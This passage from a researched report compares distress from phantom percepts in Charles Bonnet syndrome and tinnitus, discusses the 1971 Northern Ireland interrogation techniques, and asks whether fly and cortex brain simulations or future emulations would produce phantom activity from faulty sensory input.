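| Regular flicker | Moving patterns | Often, mostly geometric | Little studied |
| Retinal implant | Flashes and fatigue | Not a typical complaint | People interpret the flashes better, but they look the same |
| Cochlear implant | Beeps or distorted voices | Not a typical complaint | Speech improves greatly, music less |
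| Inverted view | A clear scene that seems to swing | Mainly false movement | Actions adapt, but the view probably stays inverted |
| Conflict between sight and balance | Nausea | A feeling of moving | Usually fades within days |
| Delayed voice | Disrupted speech | Rare | Some improvement |
| Delayed touch | A feeling that someone else is there | In some people | Little studied |

The word "chaotic" best fits the first days of using a retinal implant's camera. Even then, the flashes people saw depended on the scene closely enough that they could learn what some of them meant. Flicker can produce chaotic motion, but its most typical patterns are very regular. In the Ganzfeld, people often see nothing for several minutes.

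Organised false percepts seem to arise in two ways. When input contains little or no pattern, the brain's own activity can supply one. When signals conflict, a simple but false interpretation, such as "I am turning" or "someone else touched me", can sometimes reconcile them. Implants aren't very good at producing either kind of percept, because their signals are too strong to ignore but don't match anything the person has learned. This could explain why users usually experience confusion and effort instead.

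Practice helps most when people can act and check the result. Stratton could reach for an object and feel whether he had missed, and implant users could touch the ball that was causing the flashes. In nearly all these cases, only one or two senses were faulty, and people could remove the goggles or switch off the device. An emulation that received sight, sound, touch and balance in the wrong code from its first moment would have no reliable sense to check the others against. No human case is similar, and "chaotic" might describe the emulation's experience much better than it describes any case in the table.

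## When are phantom percepts distressing?

A person can have a phantom percept without suffering from it. In the Danish study by Nielsen and colleagues, one cataract patient with Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS) repeatedly saw still images of relatives, some of them dead, and was not distressed. Another saw detailed roads appear whenever they drove in the evening or at night, and found this severely distressing. Both knew the images were not real.

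### How many people with CBS are distressed?

The best-known figure comes from a 2014 survey by Cox and ffytche, who sent a questionnaire to 4,000 members of the Macular Society, a British charity for people with macular disease, and identified 492 people with CBS. VisionAware, an information service on sight loss, reports that 32% of them had a "negative outcome", meaning they found their hallucinations mainly unpleasant or distressing. King's College London's *Visual hallucinations more common than previously thought* reports that 38% had been startled, frightened or terrified when the hallucinations first occurred, and that 46% said hallucinations affected their daily tasks.

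In *Emotional well-being in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, Higgins, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found a much higher figure. Of 126 British adults with CBS, 55% said it had a negative effect on their lives. Nobody chose "very pleasant", the most positive of the five possible answers.

Walker, Ellett and colleagues (2026), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, surveyed 70 people, mostly in Britain. About 46% rated their hallucinations as neutral and 40% as occasionally or very unpleasant. Only 24% found them very or extremely distressing, but 44% thought their quality of life would be much or very much better without them. So some people may find hallucinations a serious nuisance, for example because they block the view, without being very distressed by them.

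The two later surveys recruited most of their participants through charities and social media. This could raise the figures for distress, because people who are frightened by their hallucinations have more reason to join a support group or answer an advertisement than people who are amused by them. Clinics avoid some of this bias if doctors ask every patient. *Characteristics of Charles Bonnet syndrome in patients with neovascular AMD* (Rule, 2021) summarises a study that screened 510 consecutive patients with "wet" macular degeneration. Forty-five had CBS, and about 30% of people with the hallucinations found them distressing. In *Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients* (Christoph, Boden and colleagues, 2024), seven of 13 people with CBS felt no fear or were indifferent.

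Referral can bias clinic figures too. Brucki, Takada and Nitrini (2009) described six patients with CBS at a Brazilian memory clinic, and five of them found their visions disturbing. People usually go to a memory clinic because they or their families are already worried.

| How researchers found the participants | People with CBS | Negative reactions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire to Macular Society members | 492 | 32% had a negative outcome | King’s College London |
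| Charities and social media | 126 | 55% reported a negative effect on their lives | Higgins and colleagues |
| Charities, support groups and social media | 70 | 24% were very or extremely distressed | Walker and colleagues |
| Consecutive patients with wet macular degeneration | 45 | About 30% were distressed | Rule |
| Low-vision clinic | 13 | 6 had negative feelings when the hallucinations began | Christoph and colleagues |
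| Patients referred for cataract surgery | 11 | 2 were distressed | Nielsen and colleagues |
| Memory clinic | 6 | 5 found the visions disturbing | Brucki and colleagues |

The gap between 32% and 55% is most likely due to differences in recruitment. Cox and ffytche wrote to members of a general macular charity, while Higgins's team also had help from Esme's Umbrella, a charity specifically for people with CBS. Question wording probably doesn't explain the gap, because Higgins's team reused Cox and ffytche's questions. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for the higher figure runs from 46% to 64%.

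Knowing more about the condition may also make charity members less distressed than other patients. *An overview of psychological and social factors in Charles Bonnet syndrome* (Jones, Ditzel-Finn and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which 87% of Macular Society members had heard of CBS, compared with 29% of a clinic group with macular degeneration. The 32% from the charity's members is nevertheless close to the 30% from consecutive patients, so about a third is a reasonable estimate.

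### Tinnitus and tinnitus disorder

A minority of people with tinnitus are badly affected by it. *The Current State of Tinnitus Diagnosis and Treatment* estimates that about 15% of the population have tinnitus and 2.4% are significantly distressed by it, which is roughly one in six people with tinnitus. *Tinnitus and tinnitus disorder* puts the share at about 20%. The American phone survey's higher figure for bothersome tinnitus isn't comparable, because it partly reflects loudness.

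How a study recruits people also affects how much distress it finds. In *Emotion dynamics and tinnitus*, nearly 64% of the people using a phone app to track their tinnitus had severe or very severe distress, but people who barely notice a sound have little reason to track it.

Some researchers now use "tinnitus" only for hearing the sound, and "tinnitus disorder" for tinnitus together with emotional distress, trouble thinking or bodily arousal that changes a person's behaviour and makes daily life harder. *Perceptual Disturbances and Disorders in the ICD-11* supports the distinction because most people with a phantom sound don't suffer from it, while a few become suicidal. There may be no sharp boundary between people who suffer from tinnitus and people who don't, and *Tinnitus and tinnitus disorder* defends the distinction partly because it is practical for doctors.

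#### Does louder tinnitus cause more distress?

The loudness of tinnitus is a poor predictor of distress. Researchers can measure loudness by adjusting a sound until the patient says it is as loud as the tinnitus. In *Brain Regions Responsible for Tinnitus Distress and Loudness*, loudness measured this way had a correlation of 0.17 with distress, which could easily be due to chance, while depression had a correlation of 0.72. Part of the correlation with depression is probably due to overlap between the questionnaires, since the tinnitus questionnaire also asks whether the sound makes people feel depressed.

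*Impact of Multiple Factors on the Degree of Tinnitus Distress* analysed 531 patients. Those with louder tinnitus were slightly more distressed, but loudness no longer significantly predicted distress once the analysis included other factors.

People's own ratings of loudness predict distress a little better. *Validation of the Italian Tinnitus Questionnaire Short Form* found a correlation of 0.27 between the two, so loudness accounted for about 7% of the differences in distress between people. Even this might exaggerate the effect of loudness, because someone who is upset by a sound may rate it as louder. On the other hand, *Development and Psychometric Validation of Tinnitus Qualities and Impact Questionnaire* suggests that clinic tests miss the effect of a person's surroundings. For example, someone might not notice a sound in a café that they would find unbearable in a quiet bedroom.

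The amount of hearing loss doesn't seem to explain the distress either. *Disentangling Tinnitus Distress and Tinnitus Presence by Means of EEG Power Analysis* found no correlation between the two. In *Psychoacoustic Tinnitus Loudness and Tinnitus-Related Distress Show Different Associations*, louder tinnitus went with stronger gamma (fast) and delta (slow) brain waves, while greater distress went only with stronger delta waves. This pattern suggests that loudness and distress are only partly separate in the brain.

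#### Signs of distress in the body

Researchers usually measure distress by asking people about it. They have also looked for bodily signs that don't depend on what a person says, with mixed results.

Some of the better evidence concerns cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. *A Scientific Cognitive-Behavioral Model of Tinnitus* describes a study by Hébert and colleagues in which people with bothersome tinnitus had higher cortisol over a week than both people without tinnitus and people whose tinnitus did not bother them. The comparison with the last group is useful because they also heard a phantom sound. But the higher cortisol could come from other sources of stress, which might also make people more easily bothered by tinnitus.

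In *Brain Areas Controlling Heart Rate Variability in Tinnitus and Tinnitus-Related Distress*, Vanneste and De Ridder (2013) cite earlier work linking distress to greater activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for fight or flight. They recorded the heartbeats and brain rhythms of 21 patients to look for the brain areas involved.

A more recent study, *Investigation of the behavior of tinnitus patients under varying listening conditions* (Sendesen and Turkyilmaz, 2024), compared 21 tinnitus patients with 26 people who had similar hearing. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort and arousal. The patients' pupils widened less while they listened to sentences, and their alpha rhythms were weaker. But neither measure was significantly related to how much the patients said tinnitus affected their lives.

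### What makes the difference?

Most evidence on what causes distress comes from surveys done at a single time, which can't distinguish causes from things that merely accompany distress. Trials of psychological therapy for tinnitus are more informative. In 2010, Martinez-Devesa and colleagues pooled eight trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The therapy improved depression and quality of life but did not make the tinnitus significantly quieter. This is good evidence that a person's reaction to a phantom sound contributes to the suffering, and that the reaction can change while the sound stays the same.

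#### Content and setting

In Cox and ffytche's survey, a negative outcome was related to fear during the hallucinations but not to the kind of thing people saw. These findings are compatible because a category such as "faces" includes both pleasant and horrifying ones. The setting also matters, as with the driver who saw roads, because a false road is dangerous to a driver even though roads are not frightening to see.

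For *‘They’re creepy creatures with human-like features’*, Jones, Ditzel-Finn and colleagues (2025) interviewed six British families with a child aged 7 to 15 who had Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS). One boy saw a frightening version of Peter Rabbit in his bedroom. Another child was more afraid of figures close by or inside the house than of those in the distance. Several parents and children said the hallucinations came without warning.

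A frightening image can cause fear while it lasts, but distress might also affect what people see. The 2021 review by Jones and colleagues describes an Australian patient who used to see intricate blue designs on a white background. After evacuating during the 2009 Black Saturday bushfires, the patient saw gruesome faces instead. This is only one case, and the change could have been a coincidence.

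#### Frequency and duration

People who hallucinate more often tend to find their hallucinations worse. In the survey of 126 people, the correlation with a negative effect on life was 0.20 for the frequency of hallucinations and 0.16 for the length of each episode. Only the correlation with frequency was statistically significant, but the two are too close to show that frequency matters more than length. Cox and ffytche found that frequent episodes and long episodes were each associated with a negative outcome.

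Constant hallucinations may be especially hard to live with. The 20 people in Walker's survey who had them reported more distress than the other 50, and were also more anxious. Constant images could cause anxiety by giving people no relief, but anxious people might also notice images that others ignore.

How many years someone has had the condition seems to matter less. Neither Cox and ffytche nor Walker's team found a link between years with CBS and distress, and the Italian study found none for tinnitus. This suggests that not everyone gradually gets used to phantom percepts, since the people who had lived with them longest would then be the least distressed. Some people may adapt in the first months, before most join a study, while others never do.

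#### Insight

Insight does not reliably prevent distress. About a third of people with CBS are distressed even though they know their hallucinations aren't real. Most of the children in the interviews also had insight, but all six families reported distressing hallucinations. One boy saw a witch on the staircase at his grandmother's house and never again entered the bedroom prepared for him there. Another child was so frightened on the way home from school that they ran across roads. The researchers found the families through an eye hospital and Esme's Umbrella, so the interviews can't show whether children are distressed more often than adults.

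Insight probably removes one source of fear, the belief that a stranger or an animal is really in the room. Several children calmed themselves by remembering that the images weren't real, and one tried to touch them to prove it. But a sudden face can frighten someone before they realise it isn't real, and six of the 13 people in Christoph's study did not at first recognise their hallucinations as unreal.

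The effect of insight on distress is hard to measure because many definitions of CBS require insight. People who remain convinced that the images are real often receive another diagnosis, such as dementia, and that condition can itself cause distress.

#### Knowing the cause

A person can know that a hallucination isn't real without knowing why it happens. In Cox and ffytche's survey, 67% of people had not heard of CBS when their hallucinations began. Those who had not heard of it, or who blamed serious mental illness, were more likely to have a negative outcome. Jones and colleagues report in their review that about a third of patients feared they were going insane, and 63% feared that others would call them insane.

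Higgins, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of an educational podcast on emotional wellbeing*, tested whether an explanation helps. They gave people with CBS a 15-minute podcast featuring a psychiatrist and a patient, then questioned them again three weeks later. Of the 54 who finished the study, 56% said beforehand that CBS had a negative effect on their lives, and 30% said so afterwards. Eight people reported a worse effect than before. The average score for negative mood, on a scale from 10 to 50, fell from 20.4 to 18.2 but remained above the general public's average of 14.

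The study had no comparison group, so some people might have improved anyway. About half of the 110 people who enrolled dropped out, perhaps including many who found the podcast useless. The podcast also taught people to change the lighting, distract themselves and manage stress, so any benefit may not have come from knowing the cause. Many participants came through charities and had probably heard the explanation already.

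In a small randomised trial of 34 people in Austria, a psychiatric evaluation helped no more than advice from an eye doctor. This suggests that an ordinary explanation may be enough for many patients, but the trial compared only two kinds of help, so it can't show how patients would have felt without either. Knowing the cause still probably relieves the fear of mental illness, but its effect on fear of the images themselves is much less certain.

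#### Control and being able to stop

In Walker's survey, 56% of people said they had no control over their hallucinations. People who reported more control had slightly better mental health, but the difference could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence against control being important, because the survey had only 70 participants and the analysis compared control with general anxiety, depression and loneliness, not with how distressing people found their hallucinations.

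Experiments with real noise provide stronger evidence. In 1969, Glass, Singer and Friedman had people work while they heard unpredictable bursts of loud noise. Some had a button that would stop the noise, but the researchers asked them to use it only if they had to. Afterwards, they spent longer trying to solve impossible puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes than people without the button. Believing they could stop the noise reduced its after-effects even when they left it on. The experiment measured performance more than suffering, and nobody has repeated it with phantom percepts.

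Most of the people in Merabet's blindfold study enjoyed their hallucinations, and people feel calm in flotation tanks, perhaps partly because they could end the session early. They had also volunteered and knew when it would end. People with CBS can sometimes end an episode, but they can't restore their sight, just as an emulation might be unable to repair its own camera. Four of the 13 people in Christoph's study could not make their hallucinations disappear at all.

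#### Anxiety, depression and loneliness

Walker and colleagues combined anxiety, depression and loneliness into a single score, because people who had one tended to have the others. People with worse scores had hallucinations that were more frequent, longer, more unpleasant and more distressing. The link was strongest for unpleasantness and distress.

The 2024 survey by Higgins's team found a similar pattern. Negative effects of Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS) correlated with negative mood (0.34) and loneliness (0.21). The link with mood remained after the researchers controlled for loneliness, but their model explained only about 10% of the variation in how negatively CBS affected people.

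These results fit three explanations equally well: hallucinations could make people anxious and lonely, people who already feel that way could judge their hallucinations more harshly, or anxiety could bring on more hallucinations. Worse sight could also cause both low mood and more frequent hallucinations, and neither team measured eyesight. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to follow people from before their hallucinations begin.

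More fear need not mean more phantom percepts, as the silent-room experiment by Denys and colleagues showed.

### Deprivation without escape: Northern Ireland, 1971

The volunteers in deprivation experiments could leave. Some researchers have asked how the same conditions affect people who can't, but no ethical experiment could test this. The closest well-documented case is the treatment of 14 men whom the authorities in Northern Ireland detained without trial in 1971. Twelve underwent it in August and two in October.

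In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights described the "five techniques". Guards put dark bags over detainees' heads and, at least at first, removed them only during interrogation. They held the men in a room with a continuous loud hissing noise, and made them stand for hours spread-eagled against a wall with much of their weight on their fingers. They deprived them of sleep and reduced their food and drink. The Compton report, an official British inquiry, estimated that individual men spent a total of 9 to 43½ hours at the wall.

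The court found that the techniques caused "intense physical and mental suffering" and acute psychiatric disturbances during interrogation. It ruled that they were inhuman and degrading treatment but not torture. The European Commission of Human Rights had earlier called them torture. Some of the men later said they had hallucinated.

The hood and the hiss resemble the goggles and fan at McGill University, so some critics described the treatment as applied sensory-deprivation research. But the men endured all five techniques together, and there was no comparison group. Other evidence gives only a rough idea of what each technique would have done alone.

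| Part of the treatment | Evidence from other settings | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hood and masking noise | The US Army's isolated volunteers were bored and restless | Disorientation and some hallucinations, but probably not extreme suffering by itself |
| Loss of sleep | Anxiety and distorted perception usually begin within 24 to 48 hours, and complex hallucinations can follow | Much of the confusion and many of the hallucinations |
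| Standing at the wall | Holding a strained position soon causes pain and exhaustion | Physical suffering, and further loss of sleep |
| Lack of food and drink | Hunger causes weakness and irritability, but severe mood changes in starvation studies took weeks | Weakness and weight loss more than acute mental disturbance |
| Fear | Alarming props alone made Orne and Scheibe's volunteers anxious | Terror, and possibly a more threatening interpretation of any hallucinations |

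The sleep figures come from *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018), a review of studies of healthy people. Because the men lost both sleep and normal sensory input, nobody can say which caused a particular hallucination. Calling their hallucinations phantom percepts without more evidence would be wrong.

Sensory loss might still have made the rest worse. A man who can't see or hear properly doesn't know who is near him, when a guard will touch him or how much time has passed. The detainees also could not end the treatment and did not know how long it would last. The experiments on noise suggest that this alone would have made it harder to bear, though their conditions were far milder.

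## What would a simulated brain do with faulty sensory input?

No emulation of a human brain exists, so nobody has tested what one would do if its senses were cut off. But researchers have simulated whole fly brains and large networks that resemble mammalian cortex, and each time they had to decide what input the simulated neurons receive when there is nothing to sense. That decision largely determines whether a simulation could produce phantom activity, meaning firing in a sensory area that resembles its response to a real stimulus when no such stimulus is present, whether or not the simulation experiences anything.

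### Fly brains that start in silence

The best whole-brain simulations are of the fruit fly, because researchers have its complete connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented the newest map, which covers a male fly's brain and central nervous system, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*.

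Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier map into a working simulation of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from excitatory neurons raise it, signals from inhibitory neurons lower it, and in between it leaks back towards the resting level. If it passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and starts again from −52. The voltage follows this rule:

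change in voltage per millisecond = (resting voltage − voltage + input) / 20

When a neuron is at rest and receives no input, the right-hand side is zero, so its voltage doesn't change. Because the rule also contains no random noise, the whole simulated brain is silent until somebody stimulates it.

Shiu and colleagues supply sensory input to their simulated fly brain by making chosen neurons fire at random moments, at a set average rate. The strengths of the connections between neurons never change. When they made sugar-sensing neurons fire 200 times a second, 455 neurons became active and more than 99% of the brain stayed silent. The model works well enough to trace a taste pathway, and 91% of the 164 predictions the team could test agreed with experiments on real flies. But inhibition has no effect on a neuron that is already silent, which may explain some of the wrong predictions.

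*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports a similarly quiet network on a brain-inspired computer chip. With about 20 input neurons and no background activity, the average neuron fired once every ten seconds. The team then made all the neurons fire at random, between 0.5 and 40 times a second, but only to measure how well the chip performed with more activity. Fly models can also be active at rest. The earlier *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* simulated the resting state of 20,089 neurons.

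### Giving the fly a body

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a version of Shiu's model that controls a virtual body. When a leg touches virtual food, the program activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The team set by hand how strongly each stimulus drives each neuron. A separate model of the fly's visual system also sends signals to the brain, but the company calls them somewhat "decorative" because they have little effect on behaviour, so someone watching only the fly's movements might not notice if its sight failed.

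Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a simulation's senses work. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very realistically, although it corresponded to no real animal. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines popular online videos in which fly connectomes seem to play computer games. Most of the systems with available code had no full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber video said the system had learned only one song and made little use of what it saw.

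### A smell circuit that stays on

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that came closer to producing phantom activity. It used the settings of Shiu's model to simulate 172,433 neurons from another fly's brain and nerve cord in a virtual body. Like Shiu's model, the network stays silent if it starts silent, but a brief burst of smell input starts activity that continues after the input stops.

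The team measured this in the Kenyon cells, about 4,500 neurons that represent smells. In a living fly, 5 to 10% of them respond to a given smell. In the simulation, 68% did, and 67% were still firing after the input ended. The activity came from a loop in the fly's first smell centre, where two groups of neurons excited each other strongly enough to keep firing without input. When the team reduced the output of one kind of neuron in the loop to 15% of its original strength, only about 4% of the Kenyon cells fired without input.

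This persistent activity differs from what probably happens in Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS) because it needs no adaptation and contains little detail. The most active Kenyon cells were 90% the same for two unrelated smells, so their firing could hardly represent either smell.

It also seems to come largely from errors in the model. A connectome of this kind doesn't show electrical connections between neurons, so some connections in the model are probably too strongly excitatory. The software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter also misclassified two large inhibitory neurons as excitatory. Correcting those two classifications reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%. A scanning error could therefore make an emulation overexcitable even if its senses had never failed.

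The stray activity also interfered with learning. Minnick and colleagues let a punishment signal weaken the connections from Kenyon cells to certain output neurons. After they paired the signal with a smell, none of 20 simulated flies went to the source of that smell. The result was the same after they gave the signal without the smell, because the Kenyon cells had been firing anyway. In the version with the weakened loop, all 20 flies reached the source after punishment without the smell. If an emulation can learn, phantom activity might leave it with false associations that persist after engineers repair its senses.

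The team also simulated a loss of sight by setting the visual signal to zero. The flies walked into a wall and stayed there. They showed no sign of avoiding phantom obstacles, but the experiment could not have revealed any, because the program turned a fly only when the signal from its simulated eyes exceeded a set level. Activity arising inside the visual system could not have triggered a turn.

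### Simulated cortex runs on artificial noise

Simulations of mammalian cortex can be much larger, but none reproduces an individual's brain. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Builders of larger models therefore must estimate most connections from statistics.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain contains, on a Chinese supercomputer. The team used magnetic resonance scans to set the number of neurons in each small block of the brain and the strength of the connections between blocks, then chose the individual connections at random. The model reproduces a brain at rest and has no eyes or ears. Each neuron instead receives its own stream of random pulses, which represents background activity.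 The connections never change, because the team considers the biological evidence too weak to set rules for plasticity across a whole brain. Feng and colleagues also mention a 2025 simulation of the entire mouse cortex, which has 9 million neurons, each modelled in more detail.

Cortical models often include random background input to replace the signals that a simulated piece of cortex would normally receive from the rest of the brain. In Potjans and Diesmann's widely used 2014 model of one square millimetre of cortex, each neuron receives about as many pulses as 2,000 outside neurons would send if each fired eight times a second. A 2020 model of the mouse's primary visual cortex by Billeh and colleagues has similar background input, but also has simulated relay neurons that respond to pictures. Because the two inputs are separate, researchers could run a deprivation experiment by switching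 off the pictures and leaving the background running.

The strength of the connections between brain areas is another uncertain setting. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of human cortex that matched recorded brain activity well only after its builders greatly strengthened those connections. In Reichert and colleagues' network, the false images depended on signals passing back and forth between layers. A cortical model's tendency to produce phantom activity might therefore depend on connection strengths that its builders adjusted for another reason.

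| Model | Source of input | Active without sensory input? | Can its connections change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues, fly brain | Random pulses to chosen sensory neurons | No | No |
| Eon Systems, fly brain in a body | Virtual taste, dust and images | Probably not from a silent start, since it uses Shiu's brain model | Largely not |
| Minnick and colleagues, fly brain and nerve cord in a body | Virtual smells and approaching objects | Not from a silent start, but a brief input can start lasting activity | One type of connection, in learning experiments |
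| Billeh and colleagues, mouse visual cortex | Pictures and artificial background | Yes, because of the background | No |
| Feng and colleagues, network the size of a human brain | Artificial background only | Yes, because of the background | No |

### What phantom activity would need

Lost input can cause organised phantom activity only if the simulated neurons have some activity that does not come from the senses. As with central gain, stronger connections can't create this activity in a silent network. Raising each neuron's own excitability could, but the activity would start abruptly. In Shiu's model, a neuron given a constant extra input of 7 millivolts never fires, while one given 8 millivolts fires about 23 times a second. With random noise, the change would be more gradual, because the noise would occasionally push the voltage over the threshold.

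Cortical models include random background input, which most fly models lack. Adding it can weaken responses to a stimulus. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random input twice a second, a feeding neuron's response to sugar fell from 1.9 to 0.35 pulses a second, too weak to pass the team's test.

The neurons' excitability must also rise after the loss, or already be high. None of the large models above adjusts excitability to keep firing rates steady. Adding a simple form of this adjustment, called homeostatic plasticity, might take less memory than adding learning. CerebroSim can save memory by recalculating connections from a random-number formula whenever it needs them, which works only if connections never change individually. But a homeostatic rule could need only one extra number per neuron, such as its firing threshold or a factor that multiplies all its inputs. That would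 be 86 billion numbers, compared with 100 trillion if every connection could change separately.

The cheaper design could be the riskier one, because it would lack the learning that stopped the false images in Reichert and colleagues' network.

Rounding could also stop adaptation by accident. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that some brain models store values with only 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. If those levels covered biases from −8 to 8, they would be about 0.06 apart. In the earlier worked example of a deprived unit, the first correction was only 0.017. A program that rounded to the nearest level after each step would discard that correction, and the unit would never adapt.

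Complex images also require learned structure, such as connections that have come to represent faces. CerebroSim has no learned structure because its individual connections are random. Simpler phantom activity, such as stripes in the visual cortex or a steady tone, might not require it.

Finally, the simulation has to run long enough for homeostatic changes, which take days in animals. Shiu and colleagues ran theirs for one second at a time, and Minnick's flies had up to 20 seconds to explore an arena. Among the models discussed here, only Reichert's tiny network had noise, adapting excitability, learned structure and enough time to adapt.

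The lack of activity resembling Charles Bonnet syndrome (CBS) in today's large brain models is therefore no evidence that emulations would not develop it. Zanichelli and colleagues require an accurate connectome and full plasticity before they call a model even a minimal emulation. As models approach that standard, they would gain the conditions for CBS-like activity that today's models lack.

### How run speed changes the waiting time

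Processes inside an emulation follow simulated time. To convert it to ordinary time, divide by the run speed:

real time = simulated time / run speed

An effect that takes 24 simulated hours to appear would take 2.4 real hours at ten times normal speed, or 100 days at a hundredth of normal speed. Shiu's model needed about five minutes of computing per simulated second on a single processor thread, so it ran at about 1/300 of normal speed.

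| Effect in people or animals | Simulated time | Real time at 10 times normal speed | At 1/100 | At 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom sounds in a silent room | 4 minutes | 24 seconds | 6.7 hours | 20 hours |
| First hallucinations in many blindfolded people | 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 300 days |
| Recovery of firing in the visual cortex of rats with one eye closed | 5 days | 12 hours | 500 days | About 4 years |

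These times assume that the builders copied the relevant process and its natural speed. Speeding up plasticity to save computing time would shorten the delay. Restarting the emulation from the same saved state every simulated hour would prevent slow changes from building up.

Repairs, however, happen in real time. If an engineer needs an hour to replace a camera, an emulation running at ten times normal speed goes without sight for ten simulated hours, which was long enough for some of the blindfolded volunteers to hallucinate. At a hundredth of normal speed, the same repair takes 36 simulated seconds.

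### Absent, noisy and mismatched input compared

The predictions below are for an emulation of a healthy adult. "Plasticity off" means all connections and the neurons' basic excitability stay as they were in the scan. Faster changes, such as shifts in attention or acetylcholine levels, can still happen if the builders copied them.

| Input | Plasticity | Expected result | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
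| Absent | Off | Silence in a model without noise. Otherwise mostly weak, shapeless activity | Strong for silence, which Shiu's model shows directly. Reichert's network before it adapted supports the rest |
| Absent | On | A quiet period, then organised activity if the model has noise and learned structure | Moderate. Reichert's network, deprived mice and blindfolded people fit this pattern |
| Noisy | Off | Activity that hides real signals, perhaps with some organised patterns within minutes | Moderate. Background noise weakened responses in the fly model, and people see shapes in a uniform field of light |
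| Noisy | On | Organised activity sooner than with absent input | Limited. Reichert's network shows it, and the McGill results loosely agree |
| Mismatched | Off | Distorted signals that still depend on the scene, and false movement if senses conflict | Indirect, from people with implants and from motion sickness |
| Mismatched | On | Partial adaptation, and perhaps a new distortion after repair | Indirect, from cochlear implants and prism glasses |

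Turning off plasticity would remove the slow mechanism that produces phantom activity, but not the fast ones. An emulation with fixed connections might still develop something like the phantom sounds people hear in a silent room, if it had the brain's own noise and could give that noise more weight.

Input can also go missing inside the brain model while the camera and microphone work, so engineers who checked only the sensory interface would miss the fault. In the connectome that Minnick's team used, software found about 37 outgoing links per Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier map. Linssen and Koene warn that missed connections could erase or distort an emulated person's memories. The missing connections could also act as a partial deafferentation. If homeostatic plasticity were on, the affected neurons would become more excitable, as they would if an eye were failing.

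Mismatched input is the hardest case to predict because homeostatic plasticity can't detect most mismatches. Homeostatic plasticity responds to how often a neuron fires, not to whether the firing is correct, so it makes no change when a badly coded signal produces the normal average rate. Correcting the code would require learning, as it does for people with cochlear implants.

The effect of a signal also depends on what the receiving neurons are already doing. When Minnick and colleagues stimulated a steering neuron on the left side of a simulated fly's otherwise silent brain, the fly turned right. When its smell receptors were also firing, the same stimulation turned it left, as it does in living flies. An interface that engineers tuned in a quiet network might therefore be mismatched once the rest of the brain is active.

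### If the person already had CBS or tinnitus

An emulation of someone with CBS could have phantom activity from its first moments, because the slow changes that make the cortex too excitable would have happened before the scan. The activity would not need a fault in the emulation or 24 simulated hours to develop, and it might not need plasticity.

To preserve a person's phantom percepts, the scan would have to record whatever causes them. Electron microscopy shows where neurons connect, but Zanichelli and colleagues write that it reveals very little about the ion channels that help set a neuron's excitability. A good scan should show lost inhibitory connections, like those in the mice from which researchers removed an eye, but it might miss higher excitability caused by altered channels. If the builders gave every neuron the same standard settings, as Shiu and colleagues did, they could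 unknowingly remove the person's phantom percepts, along with other individual features of that brain.

The emulation would not have the person's damaged eyes or ears, and a good interface could send it healthier signals than the person had received for years. In the earlier worked example, the adapted unit became far too active when its input returned. Such a unit would gradually return to normal if plasticity were on, but would otherwise stay too active indefinitely. Freezing the connections might therefore protect the emulation of a healthy person but make the problem permanent in the emulation of someone with CBS.

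CBS might fade quickly in such an emulation if plasticity were on, since many patients stopped hallucinating within hours or days of having an eye uncovered. Tinnitus is less predictable. If it came only from raised gain, better input should reduce it, as removing the plug did in the earplug study. But if years of tinnitus had strengthened the connections that carry internal noise, or the brain had learned to expect the sound, the tinnitus could persist even with a perfect interface.

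The emulation's starting state could matter too. Without input, Minnick's network was either silent or active, depending only on whether it had recently received input. Two emulations from the same scan might therefore behave differently if one began from complete silence and the other after a period of normal stimulation.

### Acquired or congenital loss?

If an emulation of an adult who could see and hear before the scan lost its senses, the loss would resemble acquired blindness or deafness, so the emulation would lack the protection against phantom percepts that people born blind or deaf seem to have. A fault would cut off its senses suddenly and perhaps all at once, so the delay before any phantom percepts would probably be hours or days, as after sudden sight loss.

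Fly simulations can't test this comparison well. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and determines much of what the brain does, whereas learning matters more in mammalian cortex. Researchers could test it in a small network like Reichert's by cutting off one copy's input before training and another's afterwards. If the theory is right, only the trained copy should produce recognisable shapes.

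An emulation could resemble a case of congenital loss if it developed from an infant's brain without ever receiving images, or if the scanned adult had been blind from birth. The adult's visual cortex would have developed without images and might already serve touch or hearing, so a stream of zeros from the camera would not be a fault in the same sense. A working camera could be more disruptive, because it would send signals in a code that this brain had never learned to use.

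## Would an emulation feel phantom percepts, and could anyone tell?

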